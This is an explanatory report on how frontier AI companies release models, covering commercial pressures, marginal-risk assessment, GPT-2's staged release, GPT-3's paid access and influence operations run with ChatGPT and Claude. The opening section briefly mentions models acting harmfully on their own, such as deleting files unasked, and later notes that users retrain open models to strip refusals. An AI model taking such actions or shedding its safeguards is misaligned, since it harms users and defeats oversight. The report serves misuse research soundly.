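# Commercial Release of Generative AI and Its Misuse in Disinformation, Cyberattacks and Autonomous Weapons

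## How AI models are released and why companies release them quickly

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of examples to produce text, images, video or software code on request. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models, and sell access to them. Many of these models' abilities are dual use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps engineers repair them but also helps intruders exploit them. How a company releases a model determines who gets these abilities and how much the company can do once someone abuses them.

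Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause harm. It differs from harmful acts that a model takes unasked, such as deleting files while working for an honest customer. Anthropic made the same distinction in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company listed "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" among the things people might do with its models, and warned separately of systems that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale." Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse, using a second model to detect dangerous requests, checking who holds an account, and banning offenders. Account checks and bans do not stop a model from acting harmfully when its user means well.

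### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six ways to release a model, ordered from most closed to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. With hosted access, people use a website or app to reach a model that runs on the developer's servers. A programming interface lets a customer's own software send requests to those servers. A downloadable, or open-weight, model is one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can copy, run and modify. A fully open release also includes the training data, code and documentation. More open releases let outsiders study and audit a model more thoroughly, but they also make misuse harder for the developer to control.

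Besides choosing a technical channel, a company can control when it releases a model and who can use it. In a staged release, the company releases the model in steps, by model size or user group, and watches for problems between steps. Under trusted access, it gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the general public, usually while keeping the model on its own servers.

| Release option | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
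| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | All use, since only its own staff have the model | Everything | Everything |
| Trusted access | The activity of a short list of vetted users | The model, its safeguards and the list | Any user's access |
| Public product | Conversations and accounts, in volumes that call for automated monitoring | The model, its safeguards and the features on offer | Any account, or the whole product |
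| Programming interface | Requests and account activity, though often not the person behind the customer's software | The model, its filters and the permitted rate of requests | Any customer's connection |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing by default | Later versions only | Further downloads from official channels; existing copies remain |

The largest change comes at the last row. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer cannot revoke copies of weights already in circulation, and that users can retrain a downloaded model until it no longer refuses requests. The developer may still have some visibility into how the model is used on a specialised hosting platform, because the host knows which models it serves and could cooperate with the developer, but it has none when people run the model on a private computer.

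Developers also have less control over the releases in the upper rows than it appears. Solaiman noted that vetted users can share passwords or screens. A staged release can also fail, as it did in 2022 when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and the weights leaked 12 days later. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned against assuming that a closed release is safe, since people find ways around the safeguards on hosted models.

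Solaiman found that between 2018 and 2022 large companies moved toward closed releases, while the most open releases came from groups founded on a principle of openness. Commercial interest partly explains why options between fully closed and fully open appeal to companies. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor each use and charge for it, but it must give customers access to earn that money.

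### The commercial pressure to release

Companies spend heavily on a frontier model before it earns any revenue. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. Until a company releases a finished model, it has no sales from that model to offset the spending, and each rival launch in the meantime lowers the price it can charge.

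Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, 2026. Revenue for July to September rose to $16.96 billion, from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

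By booking years ahead, Anthropic has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, the company would take in slightly less than that over a year, about $68 billion. It also has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Over a longer period, though, only rising sales can meet the commitments, and Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

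Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments. Kahn reported that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has offered discounts to customers who commit to multi-year minimums, but in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating." Prices already reflect this risk, with reductions and discounts taking about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

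A poorly received model may hurt a company's revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. (Annualized revenue extrapolates a month's or quarter's sales to a full year; it is an informal measure, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates its own.) The *Journal*'s anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Google's Neon model, released in late November, was already gaining market share, and Amazon launched its first open model, Ergo, in early December. A company that delayed a model by a month for extra testing that autumn could have faced two new competitors at launch.

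Something similar had happened to Anthropic a few months earlier, when its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) linked the slowdown to a run of weak models while OpenAI's Astra was impressing users, but also mentioned seasonal demand as a possible cause.

Investors watch the same numbers. OpenAI, which expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation, though a source told Forlini that the company holds $130 billion. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that they opened 34% above the offer price. Anthropic's shareholders cannot simply vote for faster releases, because its *Form S-1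 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a legal duty to balance their financial interests against a public purpose and reserves 50.1% of ordinary voting power for a company that the founders control. Investors influence Anthropic more through the price of its next round of capital, which it will probably need given its commitments.

These figures establish a motive, but they do not prove that any particular company shortened a safety test. The closest thing to direct evidence is companies' descriptions of their own choices. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* recounted in March 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. A week before the article, Anthropic had narrowed the circumstances in which it would delay a dangerous model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow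 frontier development on its own and wants any such restraint to apply to the whole industry.

### The case for early and wide release

Companies release models for profit, but release also gives people a useful tool. Users lose something for every month they go without it, and an account of the dangers of release is incomplete if it omits that loss. Kapoor and colleagues describe the benefits of open-weight models. Developers can adapt them to neglected languages, or run them on hospital or bank records that must stay on site. Scientists can repeat one another's experiments without the risk that a company will retire the model halfway through. Outside auditors and journalists can look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

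Generative AI also helps defenders. Security engineers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed inputs until something fails, and by 2023 researchers had shown that language models could extend the reach of a widely used fuzzing tool. Google used models to explain what suspicious files do. Kapoor and colleagues argued that this kind of automation favours defenders because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The argument depends on defenders having the tools and using them, so it supports giving them a capable model early more strongly than it supports releasing the model to everyone on the same day.

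Companies also release models because some things can be learned only from real use. Solaiman observed that some effects of a model may escape detection before deployment, and that a public chatbot exposes the model to a far wider range of people than any company employs. A company that hosts its model can see what these people try and add a filter as soon as the next day. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can't change copies people already have, and it may not learn about problems at all because it sees no usage logs.

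The most general argument for wider access concerns power. If a handful of rich companies keep the best models to themselves, they also decide what the models may say and who they work for. Solaiman added that these companies are mostly in Western countries, while people use their systems worldwide. Wider access reduces this control, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would do much about concentration among chip makers and data centre owners.

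### Marginal risk

Weighing such benefits against misuse requires knowing how much misuse a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, the increase in risk compared with existing technology or models already on the market. If, for example, a certain fraud succeeds 2% of the time with existing tools and 3% of the time with a new model, the marginal risk is one percentage point, or 100 more victims in every 10,000 attempts.

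Kapoor and colleagues break an assessment into six steps, which the same fraud can illustrate.

1. *Identify the threat.* Say who the fraudsters are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. *Measure the existing risk.* This is the 2%.
3. *List the existing defences.* Spam filters and bank checks already stop many attempts, whoever or whatever wrote the message.
4. *Look for evidence of the margin.* Someone has to show the rise to 3%; a demonstration that the model can write a convincing letter is not enough.
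5. *Ask how easily defences could adapt.* If banks add a check that stops one successful fraud in three, the rate falls back to 2%, at the banks' expense.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* A result from volunteers in a laboratory may not carry over to real victims.

The harm a release adds depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If a model raises fraudsters' success rate from 2% to 3% and also makes attempts so cheap that they make 30,000 instead of 10,000, the number of victims rises from 200 to 900. The choice of baseline matters as much. If a rival's public model already achieves 2.9%, a new one that reaches 3% adds a tenth of a point, and its developer can fairly call the margin small. But ten such releases in a row, each measured against the last, take the rate from 2% to 3% without any company having added much. This is a real weakness of measuring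 against competitors alone in a market with launches a few weeks apart.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. They then worked through two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence for sexual images of real people made without consent, and a low marginal risk for the automated search for software flaws. In the second case, they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, and they assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. By October 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that attackers had already used AI in "high-profile cyberattacks," including to discover vulnerabilities, so the 2024 estimate cannot be treated as current. The framework also does not settle whether to release a model, because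 it has no step for weighing benefits against risks or for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons differ

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks, which varies considerably between the three fields. An influence operation, a coordinated attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it, needs volume and an audience. Models supply the volume at almost no cost but not the audience, and a thousand fluent posts from accounts that nobody follows change few minds. Much of the defence therefore rests with social media platforms, which can remove the accounts.

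Most people lack the skill to carry out a cyberattack, and a model that can do a specialist's work removes that obstacle. Defenders have to fix every flaw because one can be enough for an attacker, who finds out at once whether an attempt succeeded. How much a release helps depends on the attacker. Well-funded state teams had automated tools long before language models, so a lone amateur may gain more from the same release.

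Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It requires a vehicle or aircraft, sensors and munitions, and the buyer is usually a state. Such a buyer negotiates a contract for an AI model rather than evading account checks, and the relevant limit is the usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model. Part of the dispute is whether a government's lawful military use is misuse at all.

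The evidence also differs. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, lists criminal misuse, damage to the reliability of information and threats to critical systems among the risks that have already caused considerable harm. It does not cover military uses.

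## GPT-2 in 2019: a model released in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it, the first prominent decision of its kind. Over the next nine months OpenAI released four versions of increasing size while outside researchers tested how justified its fears were.

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and could continue a prompt for a page or more by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive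 social media posts and spam. It called its release decision an experiment and acknowledged that the decision might be wrong.

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, not to release the full model. It changed to a "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
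| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model while the field discussed what to do about stronger ones |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found little misuse, and developers had built useful products on the smaller versions |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the August model's, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse |

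### What researchers learned between releases

OpenAI gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes the partners' first results alongside OpenAI's own.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early test, a person picked out the best samples. OpenAI reported in August that about 72% of one group of readers judged these credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Kreps and McCain then ran a test without human selection, using 300 stories from each of the three larger models. Every story continued the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate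 and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was too small to rule out chance.

Many readers noticed errors but excused them because the story seemed plausible. One objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. No respondent wrote that a machine might be the author.

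OpenAI cited the small increase in credibility, 0.19 points over the model it had released three months earlier, as a reason to release the full model. The increase over the May version was 0.84 points. Comparing each model only with the previous one can make a large total increase look small, and OpenAI had released every version itself. The survey also covered only one news topic, and it measured whether a story seemed credible, not whether it changed anyone's mind, which later persuasion experiments tested.

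Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied whether extremists could adapt the model. They made four versions of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. They used the manifestos of white supremacist killers for one version, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State for another, and anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings for the other two. The researchers prompted each version with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and fed the last sentence of each answer back in three times to get a longer text. They collected about 50 texts per version.

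The texts mostly kept to the intended ideology and quickly picked up its vocabulary. In one lapse, the white supremacist version produced text arguing for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one manifesto restates its opponents' arguments to rebut them. The study showed that a small group with a few documents could produce large amounts of propaganda. It did not test whether the propaganda would recruit anyone, and the researchers found no extremist group doing this.

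Detection software offered only partial protection. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, but it did worse on passages shorter than about 70 words, such as many social media posts. An earlier detector's accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector. Guessing would score 50%.

Even 95% is too low for a large platform. Suppose machines write 10,000 of its 1 million posts. A detector that is right 95% of the time catches 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The Middlebury researchers found that an imperfect detector can still help investigators identify suspicious networks of accounts. Grover, a detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute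 for AI, missed most of their fine-tuned texts but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. So if it flags even 1% or 2% of a network's posts, investigators have reason to check for other signs, such as shared internet addresses and posting times.

OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report some talk of misusing GPT-2, mainly for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no sign that they were writing code. The talk had declined by mid-May, which suggests that press coverage had prompted much of it.

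This is fairly good evidence about amateurs who discuss their plans in public, but weak evidence about governments and professional criminals, who do not. Several governments had experimented with language models by then, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not devote significant resources to tracking either group. It also had no usage logs to consult.

### Replication by two students

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that someone else could build the model by renting 80 graphics processors for a month. This would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

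In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling released a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they modified the published code for Grover, a model that could both generate and detect machine-written text. They recreated OpenAI's unreleased training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. The copy scored about as well as the original on most standard tests. The students reasoned that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

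By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size version. Their restraint stopped mattering once one team published, because a model that several groups can replicate stays private only until the least cautious of them releases it.

Replicating GPT-2 was still harder than one would expect from the price. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried earlier in the year with at least as much hardware as OpenAI. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, Leahy's model scored 109 on a measure of error, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2, according to Leahy's *Addendum*. Leahy had planned to publish the model anyway but decided against it after talking with other researchers.

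Because of the $50,000 cost, withholding the model also affected some groups more than others. Howard thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government expanding an existing disinformation campaign, and a government could easily afford it. Students, small companies and volunteers who might have built defences often could not. The price kept falling, and by 2024 training a model of this class cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

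### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

The February announcement irritated many language researchers. Matt Gardner, in a post reproduced by The Next Web, complained that journalists had received early access to the results under embargo while no researcher Gardner knew of had seen the large model. Zachary Lipton, in an essay carried by Zeus News, called GPT-2 good but ordinary work that tens of laboratories might match within a month or two. If so, withholding the model achieved nothing except publicity.

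Others worried more about the precedent. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, told VentureBeat that withholding models hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that large private laboratories might come to regard secrecy as acceptable. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang (2019) argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with photo editing. Zhang would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

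OpenAI's defenders did not claim that GPT-2 was catastrophic. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman supported the decision to withhold the full model, although he expected a copy within a few months. He argued that researchers and lawmakers needed to work out rules using a model whose release would do limited damage, before they faced one that could do much more. He also thought GPT-2 could do some harm by filling online discussions with short, varied comments that made an unpopular view look popular. Howard saw merit on both sides and would not say whether OpenAI should release the model.

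The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity fits the launch better than the nine months that followed. OpenAI's handling of the press was bound to attract attention, which the company may well have wanted. But a publicity stunt would not have required it to form research partnerships, publish about 250,000 samples from each model for people building detectors, or eventually release everything it had called risky. Lipton overestimated how quickly others would replicate the model but was right that OpenAI had no lasting lead.

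The direct loss to research was small, because developers built writing aids and programming tools on the smaller versions and had the full model by November. The fear of growing secrecy was better founded. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4, launched in 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications," as quoted by VentureBeat. GPT-2's release probably did not cause this, since competition alone would have been reason enough. But it did make safety a respectable reason for not publishing, which a company could then offer alongside a commercial one.

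GPT-2's staged release had some success as a trial run. Grover's developers released their model in a similar way, and Hugging Face withheld some of its own models. Giving selected partners early access became standard, and Anthropic used a version of this method when it restricted access to Claude Mythos in 2026.

But OpenAI never said in advance what evidence would make it stop the release. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plans, but it didn't specify which findings or how much use. Middlebury then showed that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The partners were also not fully independent, because they needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, although OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, later proposed that a neutral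 board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it for reporting unflattering results.

Neither the students' copy nor OpenAI's own release led to a visible wave of machine-written disinformation in 2019. Jack Clark, who had defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director, looked back on it in a 2024 essay that Willison quotes. He still thought well-informed forecasts of misuse tend to come true eventually, but wrote that the field has "a poor record" of predicting the timing, scale and severity.

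### GPT-3 and the move to paid access

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI began offering its next model, the much more capable GPT-3, through a programming interface, without releasing the weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted this with the company's earlier decision to withhold its text generator for fear of misuse.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. Selling access to the model would help pay for its research. The model was so large and expensive to run that most small businesses could use it only as a service. Keeping the weights private would also let OpenAI respond to misuse more easily.

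The first and third reasons both depend on keeping the model on OpenAI's own servers, where billing records can also help detect abuse. OpenAI could restrict GPT-3 while earning money from it, whereas with GPT-2 it had to choose between restricting the model and letting people use it.

OpenAI's controls were strict at first. It admitted customers gradually and reviewed each application before it went live, asking who the users were, how open-ended the product was and how the customer would deal with abuse. It was most wary of products that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns. OpenAI (2024) later reported that control over access had let it and Microsoft disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its later models. The hackers could have carried on if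 they had been running copies on their own machines.

Keeping the weights private helps a company both earn revenue and control misuse, but the two aims conflict over who gets access and how closely to check them. Each review takes staff time and delays a sale, and each refusal loses a customer. The company selling access decides both questions. Outside researchers also came to depend on its permission. By September 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme and was starting with a very limited number.

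Hosting GPT-3 preserved OpenAI's control for longer than withholding GPT-2 had, partly because a much larger model was harder to copy. *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) reports that Meta released an open alternative in May 2022, about two years after GPT-3. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, and said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025).

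## Influence operations run with commercial chatbots

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021 and launched ChatGPT a year later. People could now open an account within minutes, without an employee asking what they planned to write. Competitors soon offered similar chatbots on much the same terms. Propagandists signed up too, and since early 2024 OpenAI has published reports on those it catches. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, according to WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*, though that figure also includes hackers and scammers.

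These reports, together with Anthropic's, provide much of the public evidence on how influence operations use chatbots. They contain detailed accounts of what operators asked the chatbots for, but much less information about whether the operations changed anyone's mind.

### What operators use chatbots for

Operators usually start by inventing people, using the chatbot to generate names, life stories and a consistent writing style. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign in which operators posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States.

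Operators also use chatbots to write in languages they do not speak well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that wrote its prompts in Russian, asked for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. One of the group's Telegram channels posed as an American news outlet, but its profile promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy." Clumsy phrases like this used to help investigators spot foreign accounts, and a chatbot removes them at almost no cost.

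Operators then produce comments in batches, some as new posts and others as replies to real users. They also ask chatbots to write software. The Chinese group in the June report requested code to log in to several social media platforms automatically and manage the accounts' interactions. It had ChatGPT sort usernames and links for its worksheets and polish staff reports on their activities.

Influence operations can use a chatbot to fill an entire news site, although copying existing articles is sometimes easier. The Russian group promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The group used ChatGPT mainly to advertise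 the site.

The most advanced use is having the model select each fake account's actions. In 2025, Anthropic found a network that worked this way.

### A Russian front in Latin America

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts belonging to two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. It called the Russian one Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank named the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees wrote much of what the center published.

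The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work, such as writing reports to their superiors that discussed pay, hiring and dismissals. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

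Another hoax spread further. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, a Polish news site covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Much of this account comes from the operators' own reports, and OpenAI found that they had claimed credit for some events they did not cause.

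The Iranian operation relied on ChatGPT more for its published work. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the operation's social media posts drew few views or replies. The placements included work that one of the invented journalists posted on the US site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can publish without review.

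Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught. He thought AI mattered more to the Iranians, who would have struggled a few years ago to write articles that real outlets accepted. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age."

### Influence as a service

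Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that sold influence operations to clients. The business ran more than 100 fake social media accounts and used Claude both to manage them and to write their content.

Each account had a stored record of its character, political themes and past activity. When a real user the network was following posted something, Claude compared the post with an account's record and chose whether the account should like it, share it, comment or do nothing. For comments, Claude wrote the text in the account's voice. The operators then updated the record to keep the account consistent over time. Candid.Technology adds that accounts had instructions to answer with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots.

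The network served at least four campaigns with different political aims, which suggests that a commercial supplier ran it. However, the pattern also resembled state operations, and Anthropic could not confirm a link to any government. The accounts aimed to build steady relationships with real users. They interacted with tens of thousands of them, but none of their content went viral.

Firms have long sold influence operations, but automation reduces the staff they need. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services.

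### DCWeekly before and after AI

Most of these cases lack a comparison with the same operation before it used a chatbot. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides one for DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, a few months after it started using an OpenAI language model to rewrite other outlets' stories.

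Wack and colleagues examined nearly 23,000 articles from a Russian propaganda site, published before and after it began using generative AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the site doubled its output and covered a wider range of subjects after the change. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

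AI gave the site more articles of the same quality. The effect on its influence depends on how much people read. If 10,000 people visit a site each day and each reads one article, doubling the number of articles published still leaves the total read at 10,000 a day.

DCWeekly's greatest success was a single false story, published in late 2023, that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money. The story had begun as a video on an obscure YouTube channel, and the BBC found that members of the US Congress repeated it while debating further aid. The site's thousands of routine articles probably helped by making it look like a working newspaper to people who came to read about the yachts.

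### Grading how far an operation spreads

OpenAI grades influence operations on a six-point scale that Nimmo designed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) for investigators who can't see an operation's goals. The scale uses only what outsiders can observe, namely how many platforms and communities the content reached and who picked it up.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Operations with this grade from OpenAI |
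| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | A Chinese campaign against US data centres (2026) |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The highest grade among five operations in its first report (2024) |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Stop News, a Russian-linked operation (2024); the International Burke Institute, at the low end (2026) |
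| Four | Mainstream media outside the social platforms | The Iranian journalists (2026) |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark (2026) |
| Six | A policy response or a call for violence | None |

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* reported no meaningful gain in audience from the company's services. The grades have risen since then. Johnson notes that few operations have scored above 1 or 2, so the two high grades in October 2026 are a real change in what OpenAI has found. But they are a poor measure of marginal risk, meaning what AI added, because each grade covers a whole operation, including the parts that would have happened without the model. Dark Clark, for example, earned its 5 largely through a hoax on schools, and AI-generated material was a minority of the group's work.

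A category rating can also overstate the size of an operation's audience. OpenAI put Stop News in Category Three largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI revisited Stop News in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one of the operation's main X accounts had 172 followers.

The scale can also miss quiet operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral and works less well for others. For example, the network Anthropic reported sought long-term contact with chosen users, and on the published facts it would rank no higher than Three, whatever effect it had on them. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further and argues that the only test that counts is how people's behaviour changed compared with what they would probably have done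 without the operation. None of the grades is based on such a test. OpenAI also grades cases involving its own product, and Nimmo later joined the company as an investigator.

### What persuasion experiments found

Experiments can make the comparison that investigators cannot, because researchers decide who sees the message. Josh Goldstein and colleagues ran an early one with GPT-3, published in 2024 as *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), the researchers took six English-language articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They discarded any that were much longer or shorter than the human-written ones, then surveyed 8,221 Americans.

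Among people who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with its main claim. Agreement rose to 47.4% among readers of the original propaganda and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's versions. GPT-3's versions could be as persuasive as the originals when a person improved the instructions or picked the best results. With a few minutes of work, an operator fluent in English could therefore replace a skilled writer, even using a model that is now six years old.

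Later experiments tested persuasion through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a percentage point on average, surprisingly little given the public concern about personal targeting. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

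*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, 2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested whether conversations with a chatbot could shift support for real candidates. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

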